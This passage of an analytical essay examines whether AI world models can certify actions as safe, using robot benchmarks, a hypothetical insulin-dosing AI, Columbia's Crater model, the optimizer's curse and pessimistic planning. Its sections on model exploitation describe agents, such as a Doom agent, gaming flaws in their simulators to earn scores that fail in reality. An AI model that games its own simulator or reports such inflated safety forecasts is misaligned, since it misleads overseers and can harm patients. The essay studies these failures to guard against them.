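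Several of the newer studies also show the direction of the error. *ProWorld* (2026) reports r = 0.95 across 12 combinations of policy and task. Before its developers added examples of failure to the training data, r was already 0.93, and the line that best fitted the results was

predicted success = 0.76 × real success + 18.41

with both rates in per cent. According to this line, a policy that always fails would appear to succeed 18% of the time, and one that really succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed 26% of the time. The examples of failure reduced the second figure to about 19%. *DreamTrue* (2026), which uses a conventional simulator as its comparator, traces a similar excess in older models to rollouts in which the robot misses an object and the video shows it completing the task anyway. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) finds that both of the models it tests make tasks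 look easier than they are, though with only 5 real trials for each policy and task.

| Study | Comparator | Correlation | Error in predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quevedo and colleagues, early version | Conventional simulator | Ranking correct | Too low for familiar actions, too high for noisy ones |
| Quevedo and colleagues, *WorldGym* | Real robots, 3 policies | 0.78 by task | 3 to 4 points, in both directions |
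| Choromanski and colleagues | Real robots, 8 policies | 0.86 for one policy under four changes | Too low |
| *ProWorld* | Real robots, 12 policy–task pairs | 0.95 | Too high where real success is low |
| *DreamTrue*, older models | Conventional simulator, 24 conditions | Strong linear trend | Too high where true success is low |
| *Persistent Robot World Models* | Real robots, 3 policies and 3 tasks | Higher than for an earlier model | Too high |

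A gap between simulated and real success rates could come from the world model, too few real trials, or errors in judging whether the simulated task succeeded. A policy that succeeds half the time will score 3 or fewer, or 7 or more, in about a third of all sets of 10 trials. Many studies use a vision-language model, an AI that interprets images and text, as the judge. When Quevedo and colleagues checked theirs on real robot videos, it recognised 81% of the successes. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) also checks its judge, on 48 real episodes that people had already labelled.

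Correct rankings are still useful. A robotics company with eight versions of a policy can test the two that look best and save weeks of work, and if the simulator is wrong it loses little. Developers can also use a flawed simulator to look for failures. Choromanski and colleagues generated scenes with hazards and found that a simulated robot told to grab a red block touched a person's hand, and one told to close a laptop shut it on a pair of scissors. They rebuilt the scenes with props, and the real robot did the same. Developers can check each predicted failure this way, but when 10,000 rollouts show no failure, they have no particular case to rebuild.

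### Whether world models recognise failures

A clean rollout is evidence that an action is safe only if the model predicts harm when an action is harmful. Several studies have found that robot world models are poor at this. In one example from *MiraBench* (2026), the real robot fails to lift a milk carton, but the predicted video shows it grasping and lifting the carton. *MiraBench* calls this "optimism bias" and attributes it to training data in which most attempts succeed. A glucose model trained on hospital records could have the same bias if doctors dose carefully and dangerous lows are rare.

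In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared a released world model's predictions with the verified outcomes of robot actions. They took successful robot demonstrations, altered the movements, for instance by weakening the grip or releasing the object early, and ran the altered versions to see which ones failed. One set of tasks gave 484 failures and 1,196 successes. The model gave success-like scores to 79% of the failures and about 70% of the successes. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random success above a random failure, was 0.497, where guessing gives 0.5, so its predictions of success on these tasks were no reason to expect success.

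Further training on the altered demonstrations partly corrected the model. It reduced the share of failures with success-like scores to 30% and raised the AUROC to 0.743, but it also increased false alarms on successful actions from 31% to 38%. In two sets of tests on a physical robot arm, where the team judged predicted images by their resemblance to recorded outcomes, success-like predictions for failing actions fell from 27 of 30 to 10 of 30.

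Xu and colleagues also show why it isn't enough to count the failures a model misses. On another set of tasks, the same released model predicted failure for nearly everything. It therefore gave success-like scores to only 2.5% of failures, but it also classed more than 99% of successes as failures.

A model may predict the right success rate for the wrong reasons. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven world models matched reference environments on why, where and under what conditions policies failed. The main tests used five policies on 20 tasks, with a conventional simulator as the reference. The best model's success rates had a correlation of 0.597 with the simulator's, but the correlation for the stage at which policies failed was only 0.052. When the team ran the simulator again, the same two correlations with its first run were 0.942 and 0.903, so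 chance variation explains little of the gap.

The team then searched the reference simulator for pairs of neighbouring conditions with success rates at least 30 points apart. They chose 60 pairs before testing any world model and measured the reference rates again with fresh random draws. The seven world models understated the change in 400 of 420 comparisons (95%). In one task, a robot had to adjust a bottle, and its success rate fell from 100% to 0% when the bottle started at −80 degrees instead of −60. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points.

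This kind of error is especially dangerous for a safety decision. A doctor wants to know the dose at which the risk of low blood sugar starts to climb steeply. A glucose model that smooths out that climb could match the average outcome across all doses and still make the doses just past that point look safe.

### Correct rankings with wrong failure rates

A correlation (r) measures how closely predictions and outcomes follow a straight line, not whether they are equal. Multiplying every prediction by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves r unchanged. The invented figures below compare four rules for choosing insulin doses.

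| Dosing rule | Real rate of dangerous lows | Predicted rate | Real lows in 10,000 doses | Predicted lows in 10,000 doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.1% | 100 | 10 |
| B | 2% | 0.2% | 200 | 20 |
| C | 4% | 0.4% | 400 | 40 |
| D | 8% | 0.8% | 800 | 80 |

The world model ranks the rules perfectly, with a correlation of exactly 1, but every risk it predicts is ten times too low. If the hospital permits a rule only when it causes lows after at most 1% of doses, all four rules pass in simulation but only A passes in reality. The world model would still be a good way to choose between A and D.

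The hospital could multiply the predictions by ten if the same factor applies to the next rule, and there are statistical methods for combining a few real trials with many simulated ones. But the error may change size or direction. The early model of Quevedo and colleagues was too pessimistic about familiar actions and too optimistic about noisy ones, so a correction fitted to the familiar actions would have raised the predictions for the noisy ones, which were already too high. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* warns more generally that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the model.

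Some world models also get the absolute rates nearly right. *WorldGym* came within 3 or 4 percentage points, which may be close enough to judge whether a robot can put a carrot on a plate. That error is far too large for a hospital with a limit of 1%, because a model that is off by 3 points could predict no lows for a rule that causes them after 3% of doses.

A world model can predict the overall rate of lows accurately and still underestimate the rate for a group of patients at high risk. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 insulin doses go to patients with failing kidneys, whose bodies clear insulin slowly. Lows follow 30 of those 100 doses and 99 of the other 9,900, for an overall rate of 1.29%. A world model that leaves out kidney function predicts a rate of 1% for everyone. Its overall error is only 0.29 percentage points, but for patients with failing kidneys it predicts one low where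 30 occur. If the patient with a glucose of 400 mg/dL has failing kidneys, the nurse can't rely on the model's overall accuracy.

A patient-by-patient comparison would expose this error if developers reported how many of the real lows the model predicted. The number of lows in the comparator then matters more than the number of patients. If 2% of 500 patients have a low, there are only 10 lows to predict. Even a model that misses a quarter of all lows would catch all 10 with a probability of

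0.75^10 ≈ 0.06

To show with 95% confidence that the model catches at least 95% of lows, developers would need it to catch 59 out of 59, since 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. If 2% of patients have a low, they would need to follow about 2,950 patients. They would need another 59 lows from each group they wanted to make the same claim about, such as patients with failing kidneys.

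## Applicability: relying on the model for untested actions

Suppose the insulin AI's developers follow 2,950 patients, and the world model catches all 59 lows. The hospital then has good evidence that the model is accurate for patients like those at the doses they received, but none of them received more than 10 units. Before anyone can use the result to support an 18-unit dose, they have to argue that the model is also accurate at that dose. Engineers use the term "applicability" for how far validation evidence bears on the proposed use.

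Under V&V 40, developers compare both the outputs they checked and the conditions they tested with those in the context of use. The FDA has device makers argue the point twice, once when they plan the evidence and again when they have the results. At the second stage, its 2024 webinar slides suggest considering whether the tests covered all the relevant features of the model, how the predictions compare with safety thresholds, and what the limitations are. For the 18-unit dose, such an argument might start from a list of differences:

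| | Validation tests | Proposed use | Could the difference hide a low? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | Up to 10 units | 18 units | Yes, if large doses act more strongly or for longer |
| Starting glucose | Mostly 200 to 300 mg/dL | 400 mg/dL | Possibly |
| Time span | Six hours | Six hours | No difference |
| Output | Lowest glucose reading | Lowest glucose reading | No difference |

The developers then have to explain why each difference doesn't matter, or allow for it with a margin. They could perhaps do this for the starting glucose, if some of the patients began near 400, but they have no data that would let them do it for the dose.

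An engineer with a test rig could close such a gap by running another test. The FDA notes in its slides that V&V 40 implicitly assumes well-controlled bench tests planned in advance, in which engineers can choose conditions close to the intended use. The insulin AI's developers instead have hospital records, in which doctors chose the doses.

### Crater and the loss of Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and breached the heat shield on the leading edge of the left wing, according to the official findings reprinted by Spaceflight Now. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August 2003 that engineers had relied on a program called Crater to estimate the damage while Columbia was still in orbit.

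Crater is a single equation. Engineers wrote the first version in 1966 to estimate damage from micrometeoroids, and between 1979 and 1985 they adapted it to the tiles on the underside of the shuttle. It gives the depth p to which a projectile of length L and diameter d penetrates a tile:

p = 0.0195 (L/d)^0.45 · d · ρ_P^0.27 · (V − V\*)^(2/3) / (S_T^(1/4) · ρ_T^(1/6))

Here ρ_P is the density of the projectile, V is its speed at right angles to the surface, V\* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and S_T and ρ_T are the strength and density of the tile. If a projectile keeps its proportions, density and speed but triples in diameter, the predicted hole is three times as deep. The equation gives a depth for any diameter, including sizes no one has tested.

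| Property | Validated range | Foam that hit Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2.0 inches | 6 inches |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |
| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 feet per second |

The foam was within the limits for proportions, density and speed, so checking only those three would not have revealed a problem. But it had 400 times the volume of the largest test piece. During the flight, the engineers thought it might be as large as 20 by 16 by 6 inches, or 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the volume of that piece. Nobody had tested larger pieces because nobody believed such debris could hit the shuttle.

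Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile, which would have exposed the aluminium airframe to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this prediction for two reasons. Crater had predicted deeper holes than those measured in tests with small projectiles, so they regarded it as conservative. The equation also left out the tile's dense lower layer, which is much stronger than the rest. The second reason may hold for projectiles of many sizes, but Crater's tendency to overestimate depth was known only from pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, so the engineers were extrapolating the model's error as well as its prediction.

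For the carbon panels on the leading edge, where the fatal breach occurred, the team used a similar equation that engineers had fitted to ice impacts in 1984. It indicated that ice would break through at angles above 15 degrees, and one of the foam's 15 possible paths ended at a panel at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the team judged, without a new calculation, that foam would not penetrate at angles up to 21 degrees. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this, but nobody analysed the panels in any other way.

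Managers heard little about these extrapolations. A slide shown to the mission's evaluation staff had a title about the "conservatism" of the test data and ended with the line "Volume of ramp is 1920cu in vs 3 cu in for test". Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information whose critique the board reprinted, suggested that the title should have described the models as irrelevant. Senior managers spent about three minutes on the topic in their meeting. The engineers had also asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, which would have been direct evidence, but managers had refused. The board concluded that NASA had inverted the burden of proof by making engineers show that the shuttle was unsafe.

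Crater's warning shows that some predictions made outside a model's validated envelope deserve attention. A forecast of harm can justify a closer look, which usually takes little effort, even if nobody knows how accurate the forecast is. A forecast of safety is different because people act on it by going ahead. A dangerous low in some of the rollouts for 18 units would have given the hospital a good reason to stop and investigate, but the absence of lows is a weaker reason to inject.

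### NASA's rule for results outside the envelope

A NASA team then looked for lessons that applied across the agency. The fourth action in its report, NASA's *A Renewed Commitment to Excellence* (2004), led to the modelling standard. Work started in May 2005, and the agency issued an interim version in December 2006, according to a NASA presentation (2010).

The current NASA standard distinguishes between the inputs for which a model produces results at all and its "domain of validation", the region in which its results compare favourably with real data. Engineers may use a model outside that domain, but then they have to attach a warning, which the standard calls a placard. The placard states which limit they exceeded, by how much, and what this does to the results. When they report to decision makers, they must repeat warnings about exceeded limits and at least describe the likely impact.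 For the insulin AI, a placard might read:

*Dose of 18 units; largest dose in validation data 10 units; limit exceeded by 80%. Error of forecast unknown. Actual glucose may fall below 54 mg/dL.*

A nurse who saw this next to "0 lows in 10,000 rollouts" would be much less likely to take the zero as a measured risk. One weakness of the rule is that people can carry on despite a placard, as they did after the slide about the foam, which included the essential fact in its last line. For a decision that could kill someone, a hospital might prefer software that withholds the forecast, as Oefinger and colleagues require at level L2 and above on their ladder.

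### The action-coverage gap

Crater's users could look up its limits in a table, but a learned world model has no such table unless its developers make one. Its limits depend on which actions people happened to take. Oefinger and colleagues call this the action-coverage gap. They treat it as a case of off-policy evaluation, which means judging one way of choosing actions from records of another. The records support such a judgement only where the two ways of choosing overlap.

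This overlap concerns combinations of situation and action. The hospital's records might contain many 8-unit doses, all given to patients above 300 mg/dL. A forecast for 8 units at 180 mg/dL would then be an extrapolation, although both numbers are common in the records. Coverage can also be thin well before it reaches zero. Suppose that 12,000 records involve 4 units and only 40 involve 10 units, and that 2% of 10-unit doses cause a dangerous low. The probability that none of the 40 records contains one is

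0.98^40 ≈ 0.45

The developers would then have nearly even odds of training the model on 10-unit doses that all looked harmless.

Training a policy is easier in this respect, because a policy mainly has to learn good actions, while a world model also has to be reliable for poor, exploratory and even random ones (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026, *World Action Verifier*). Data on such actions are scarce in robotics because collecting them is slow, expensive and sometimes unsafe. Collecting them in a hospital would usually be unethical, since staff would have to give patients doses they expected to be harmful.

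### Why recorded doses can mislead

Doctors tend to give large doses of insulin to patients whose bodies respond weakly to it, so the people who received 10 units differ from those who received 4. This is called confounding, and it can distort forecasts even for doses that are common in the records.

Suppose that each unit lowers glucose by 20 mg/dL in sensitive patients and by 12 in resistant ones. Nine out of ten patients who received 4 units were sensitive, and nine out of ten who received 10 units were resistant. The average falls in the records are then

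4 units: 4 × (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 12) = 76.8 mg/dL

10 units: 10 × (0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 12) = 128 mg/dL

A network that can't distinguish the two groups would learn that six extra units lower glucose by only 51.2 mg/dL, or about 8.5 per unit. If it extended this trend to 18 units, it would predict a total fall of about 196, from 400 to 204. A resistant patient would actually fall to 184 and a sensitive one to 40. The forecast is too high for both groups, and 10,000 rollouts that vary randomly around 204 could easily include no dangerous low.

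The same network would also be wrong within the recorded range. For a sensitive patient at 250 mg/dL, it would predict that 10 units lowers glucose to 122 mg/dL, when the real result would be 50. Testing it on new records from the same hospital might not expose the problem, because the same doctors would have chosen doses in the same way. The average error at 10 units would be zero, although for one patient in ten, glucose would fall 72 mg/dL further than predicted.

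Oefinger and colleagues explain the cause with probabilities. A model trained on logs learns p(o′ | o, a), the distribution of the next observation o′ when somebody observed o and then chose action a. To choose a dose, the hospital needs the distribution that would follow if the system imposed a on a patient, which statisticians write as p(o′ | o, do(a)). The two are equal if nothing outside o influenced both the choice and the outcome. Developers can get closer to meeting this condition by giving the model whatever the doctors knew, such as the patient's weight and earlier responses to insulin. They could also use data from a trial that assigned doses at random within a safe range, so that the dose didn't depend on the patient.

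### Rehearsing new actions

People most want simulated rehearsal for new actions, where gaps in the records make the model least reliable. If thousands of similar patients have already received 6 units, the hospital can look up what happened to them, and a rollout adds little. A rollout may be the only forecast available if nobody has received 18 units, but it also has the least support in the records.

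A world model can be useful between these extremes. The records may contain no patient with exactly this history, weight and glucose who received 7 units after a late dinner, but they may contain many who differ slightly in each respect. The model can combine those cases better than a person searching the records. Developers can check how well it fills the gaps between recorded cases by hiding some cases from it during training. They can't check its predictions for an 18-unit dose this way, because that dose is outside the recorded range.

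### Whether learned mechanisms extrapolate

The main reply is that a good model learns how the world works, so it can predict outcomes that aren't in its training data. Physicists use Newton's laws to predict the paths of spacecraft that haven't flown yet. A network that had learned how insulin acts in the body might likewise give a sound forecast for 18 units.

Recent robotics research offers some support. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) presents DreamZero, a robot system built on a video generator that predicts both the future scene and the robot's actions. In tests on real robots, DreamZero generalised to new tasks and environments more than twice as well as leading systems that turn images and instructions directly into movements. *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several systems of both types under changes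 to lighting, layout, instructions and other conditions. Under these changes, the best systems based on world models succeeded in 74.2% of trials on a benchmark for two-armed robots and 82.2% on one for single-armed robots.

*World Action Planner* (2026) gives more direct evidence about rehearsal. It compares the full system with a version that uses the same agent and the same method of proposing actions but carries out the proposals without simulating them. The full system did better, which the paper attributes to the imagined rollouts and the search over actions. The agent still caused collisions when told to keep clear of obstacles, and only rehearsal reduced them.

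These results don't show that the models forecast untested actions accurately. Zhang, Li and colleagues changed the robot's surroundings and instructions but did not test whether predictions remained correct for movements outside the training range. They also found that a conventional system could be equally robust if trained on enough varied data. A robot can succeed at a new task without relying on an accurate forecast. *MV-WAM* (2026) cites a study of a system called Fast-WAM, which found that predicting the future helps mainly by improving the network's internal representations during training, and much less when the robot predicts the future before acting.

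Other evidence is less favourable. Liu and colleagues write that existing world models often produce futures that look plausible but don't match the given action, and that models trained on data from particular policies often perform much worse with others. In the early study by Quevedo and colleagues, for example, the world model predicted some successes for a policy whose noisy actions always failed. The Decoder's *World action models give robots the ability to simulate consequences* describes a 2026 survey that says there is no metric for whether an imagined future and the executed movement are causally consistent. The survey also warns that a confident wrong prediction can set off a long chain of actions that is hard to stop.

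The reply is therefore right in principle, but developers have to show that their model has learned the relevant mechanism. People trust Newton's laws because they have predicted correctly in very different circumstances, and engineers know roughly where they fail. Robot models can also learn from huge numbers of videos in which objects fall, slide and break. A glucose model has no comparable source unless its developers add other hospitals' records or established equations for how insulin acts.

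The insulin AI's developers could test extrapolation by training a copy of the model on doses up to 7 units and comparing its forecasts with the outcomes of doses from 8 to 10. If the copy failed, they would have no reason to trust the full model at 18 units. If it passed, they would know that it could extrapolate by about 40% in that range. That would give some support to a forecast at 12 or 14 units, but less to one at 18, which is 80% above the highest recorded dose. Insulin's action could also change between 10 and 18 units in a way that can't be seen at smaller doses.

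### Disagreement among an ensemble

A system can refuse to forecast outside its envelope only if it can detect when a case falls outside. For dose alone, a simple rule such as "no forecasts above 10 units" is enough. Unusual combinations of dose, glucose, kidney function and recent meals are much harder to list, and listing unusual camera images is practically impossible. Developers therefore look for statistical signs that a case is unfamiliar.

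One method uses an ensemble, a group of models trained separately on the same records. Each starts from different random weights, so they tend to agree where the data constrain them and may drift apart elsewhere. Five glucose models might predict these lowest readings:

| Case | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 units at 300 mg/dL | 196 | 201 | 198 | 204 | 199 | 8 |
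| 18 units at 400 mg/dL | 48 | 97 | 131 | 74 | 160 | 112 |

If the developers set a limit of 30 mg/dL on the range, the system would forecast the effect of 6 units but give no forecast for 18. The insulin AI's 10,000 clean rollouts could all have come from a network like model 3. Running that network another 10,000 times would not have shown that model 1 predicts a dangerous low.

Agreement between models is much weaker evidence. All five models could learn the same false pattern from the confounded records and predict 204 mg/dL for a patient whose level would fall to 40. Liu and colleagues find that checks based on a model's own uncertainty or on disagreement between models often share the model's blind spots. These checks work fairly well in familiar regions, where the model is accurate, and poorly in unfamiliar ones, where a check matters most. Oefinger and colleagues accordingly call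 ensemble disagreement a heuristic.

Liu and colleagues propose a different check. They train one network on videos to suggest plausible future states, and another to infer which action would lead from the present state to each of them. The world model then predicts the result of that action, and a large mismatch between the predicted and suggested states points to an error. Inferring the action can be easier than predicting its result because it requires only the few features that the action affects. On nine simulated tasks, the method halved the data needed to train the world model and improved the resulting policies by more than 22%.

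But the network that infers actions has to learn from the same limited records of actions as the world model, so an 18-unit dose would be outside its training data too. The method also improves the model by carrying out the action with the largest mismatch and recording the result. That is reasonable for a simulated robot, but a hospital can't test the least understood dose on a patient.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

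Conformal prediction, which Geng and colleagues used to bound the gap between camera images and their model, gives a mathematical guarantee without assuming that the model is good. It needs a calibration set of real cases that the developers kept out of training. For glucose, it could work like this:

1. The developers take n calibration patients and calculate for each one how far the measured lowest glucose fell below the forecast.
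2. They sort these errors from smallest to largest.
3. They choose an acceptable failure rate α and find the error at position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this error q.
4. For a new patient, they subtract q from the forecast and use the result as a lower bound.

If the new patient is exchangeable with the calibration patients, then

P(measured lowest glucose ≥ forecast − q) ≥ 1 − α

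Cases are exchangeable if their order carries no information, so any of them could equally well have been the new one. With n = 99 and α = 0.05, k is 95. The new patient's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. If q is 30 mg/dL, subtracting it from a forecast of 130 gives a lower bound of 100. A bad model has larger errors and so a larger q, but the guarantee still holds.

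The 95% is an average over all patients, so the bound could hold for nearly everyone and still be wrong for most patients with failing kidneys. A 5% failure rate would also be far too high if each failure meant a dangerous low. A hospital could choose α = 0.001, but it would then need at least 999 calibration patients to get any finite bound.

Developers can also adapt the method to detect unfamiliar cases. They choose a measure of how unusual a case is, such as its distance from the nearest training record, and calculate

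p = (1 + number of calibration cases at least as unusual) / (n + 1)

If the 18-unit proposal is more unusual than all 99 calibration cases, p is 0.01, and a system that refuses whenever p is 0.05 or less would refuse it. Under exchangeability, such a system wrongly refuses at most 5% of ordinary cases. This limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee catching unfamiliar cases. If the measure used the patient's glucose history but not the dose, the 18-unit proposal could seem ordinary. Oefinger and colleagues say that reliable detectors that work across different kinds of robot don't yet exist.

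A planner also breaks the exchangeability assumption behind the lower bound, because doctors chose the doses in the calibration set, while the planner chooses new doses after looking at the forecasts. Suppose the four largest errors, all well above 30 mg/dL, came from the only four calibration patients who received 9 or 10 units. The bound works for the doctors' mix of doses because such doses are rare. If the planner proposes 9 or 10 units for 40% of its patients, the bound could fail for about 40% of all its patients instead of 5%. The planner may raise the failure rate further by favouring doses whose results the model wrongly predicts to be good.

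Statisticians can correct for a changed mix by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the planner's choices. To do this, they need to know how often the doctors and the planner each choose a given dose for a given kind of patient. The weight is the planner's probability of choosing that dose divided by the doctors' probability, so it has no finite value at 18 units, because the doctors never gave that dose.

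The hospital could also collect new calibration cases while the AI proposes doses up to 10 units and staff supervise the results. Those cases would reflect the planner's own choices, so the guarantee would apply to later patients as long as neither the planner nor the mix of patients changed. A bound for larger doses would require outcomes from people who had received them, perhaps in a closely monitored study that raised the limit by a unit or two at a time.

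## When the AI that proposes the action also owns the simulator

More data on large doses would improve the insulin AI's world model, but the same system would still choose the dose, simulate it and report the result. This creates two problems. A planner that compares many actions tends to pick one whose outcome the model predicts too favourably. And if the policy and the simulator learned from the same records, the simulator is likely to miss the same hazards as the policy.

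### The winner of a search

Suppose a planner compares 100 ways of giving insulin that differ in dose, timing and whether staff split the injection. Each would actually lower the patient's glucose to a minimum of 60 mg/dL. The world model's forecasts of this minimum have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation s of 20 mg/dL. The forecast for any one plan is right on average, but the planner picks the plan with the highest forecast, and that forecast is probably much too high.

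| Plans compared | Average overestimate for the winner | With s = 20 mg/dL | Average forecast for the winner (truth: 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 3 | 0.85s | 17 | 77 |
| 10 | 1.54s | 31 | 91 |
| 100 | 2.51s | 50 | 110 |
| 1,000 | 3.24s | 65 | 125 |

Only about one plan in 160 has a forecast at least 50 mg/dL too high, but the forecast for the winner among 100 plans is too high by 50 mg/dL on average. Developers who validated the model on randomly chosen plans could accurately report a standard deviation of 20 and still badly mislead the hospital about the error for the chosen plan. Running 10,000 rollouts of each plan wouldn't help, because repetition averages out the chance variation inside the model, while s describes how far the model's average forecast is from the truth.

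The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. The figure of 0.85 in the table comes from their example of three equally good options, quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum. The effect also occurs outside AI. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) describes the same bias wherever someone picks the decision that scores best on a dataset and then uses the same data to estimate how well it will perform.

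The overestimate is smaller if the options really differ, as Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* the original paper, confirm. If the true low points are also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of t, the average overestimate for the best of 100 plans is

2.51 s² / √(s² + t²)

With s = 20, the overestimate falls from 50 mg/dL when t = 0 to 22 when t = 40, because the plan with the best forecast is then more likely to be one of the better plans. The overestimate is also smaller if the forecast errors are correlated. The forecasts for 17 and 18 units, for example, come from the same network and are probably wrong in the same direction. With t = 0 and a correlation of 0.75 between every pair of errors, selection adds 25 mg/dL instead of 50. But any error that all the forecasts share remains, and comparing the plans with one another can't reveal it.

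Engineers who optimise designs in simulation face the same bias. If they try 1,000 shapes for a bracket and keep the one with the lowest predicted stress, they probably keep one whose stress the program underestimates, so they test it again. A finer calculation can remove numerical errors, but only a prototype on a test rig provides new information about the real bracket. A fresh measurement removes the selection bias because nobody chose the design for its error in that measurement. The bias returns if the engineers test ten prototypes and report the best result without repeating that test. The hospital can't re-test its chosen option without injecting the patient.

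### Model exploitation

*Model exploitation* is AI researchers' term for a planner's tendency to choose actions whose results its model wrongly predicts to be good. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), researchers wrote of "exploiting" a model's uncertainty in the 1990s, but "model exploitation" became an established term only after 2018.

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to play a version of the video game Doom in which monsters shoot fireballs and the score is the number of time steps the agent survives. They recorded 10,000 games in which the agent moved at random, fitted a world model to the recordings, and then trained the agent entirely inside that model. In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting or made fireballs vanish as they formed, neither of which happens in the real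 game.

A setting called temperature controls how random the world model's predictions are. Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents at several temperatures and tested them in the real game:

| Temperature | Score in the world model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The two agents with nearly perfect simulated scores did slightly worse in the real game than an agent that moves at random, which scores 210. Exploitation was only part of the reason. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never shot, whatever the agent did, so it had nothing to learn. Raising the temperature made the model's flaws harder to exploit, but raising it too far made the simulated game too difficult. Ha and Schmidhuber also point out that their agent could read the model's hidden state, which is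 like giving a player access to the game engine's memory. An insulin planner should receive only information that a sensor or a nurse could provide.

### Pessimistic planning

Two methods from 2020 make a planner pessimistic about actions that the data don't cover well. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

Here r is the reward for action a in state s, u is an estimate of the model's error there, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose 18 units earns 90 points in the rollouts and 10 units earns 70. If the penalties are 30 and 2 points, the scores become 60 and 68, and the planner chooses 10 units. *MOReL* (2020) instead ends a rollout when the uncertainty passes a threshold, which keeps the agent away from states the model can't predict reliably.

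Yu and colleagues prove that their penalised score is a lower bound on the true one, as long as u is never smaller than the model's real error. Nobody knows the real error, so in practice they estimate u from the variance that the learned model itself predicts. If that estimate gave 18 units a penalty of 10 points instead of 30, that dose would have the highest score, at 80. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that such estimates may be inaccurate outside the data, especially when the data cover little.

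Pessimism can also make a planner miss better actions. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two slot machines. The data cover only one of them, which pays out half the time. A sufficiently pessimistic agent plays that machine forever, even if the other is much better. The paper's method averages over many plausible models and lets the agent learn from what happens when it acts. Across 33 benchmark datasets, it was competitive with the leading pessimistic methods and set records on seven. But the agent has to try the unknown machine to find out whether it is better. In a hospital, trying the unknown option would mean injecting the 18 units, so the case for pessimism is much stronger there than in a game.

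### How well the remedies work

Recent experiments show that a longer search can make plans worse. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) used a planner that tries 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 with the best forecasts, draws 300 new ones from around those, and repeats the process. After every round, they ran the current plan in a conventional simulator. On a task where an agent has to pass through a door in a wall, 56% of plans succeeded after 11 rounds, but only 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the forecasts kept improving.

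The tests covered 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of these, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. The forecasts were not a useful guide to which plans had failed. On the wall task, they separated failing from successful plans with an AUROC of 0.51, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Remedy on the wall task | Final plans that succeeded |
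|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Keep every action within the range of the training data | 52% |
| Stop the search early | 56% |
| Penalise disagreement among five models | 61% |
| Round-trip check | 76% |
| Correct the training data and retrain | 82–85% |

The round-trip check uses a separate small network to infer the action that would lead from one predicted state to the next. If this differs from the planned action, the plan gets a penalty. The check brought no significant gain to planners that already worked well, and on one task success fell from 67% to 52%. Liu and colleagues argue that making the forecast before inferring the action can be brittle, because a bad forecast may produce states unlike any that the second network has seen, making its answer unreliable too. Their *World Action Verifier* infers the action first.

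Tian and colleagues traced the failures on the wall task to the training data. The stored positions showed the agent moving only half as far as it did in the images, so the world model learned to underestimate the effect of the agent's actions. The model's error on validation data still looked normal. An insulin model trained on hospital records could fail in the same way if some wards had entered doses in the wrong unit.

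A model can also be a useful judge of some actions and a useless judge of others. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, took 300 situations in a simulated maze and carried out eight action sequences from the training data and eight that a planner had optimised against the world model. The model's ranking of the recorded sequences had a correlation of 0.41 with their actual results. For the optimised sequences the correlation was −0.03, and the model was about nine times as overoptimistic. The paper explains this by splitting the direction in which the planner changes an action into two parts:

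−∇C_pred = −∇C_true + ∇ε

C_pred and C_true are the predicted and true distances from the goal, and ε is the amount by which the model underestimates the distance. A change to the action can therefore reduce the predicted distance by bringing the agent closer to the goal, by increasing the underestimate, or both. The optimised sequences still ended closer to the goal than the recorded ones, so a planner can find a good action even if its forecast for that action is far too favourable.

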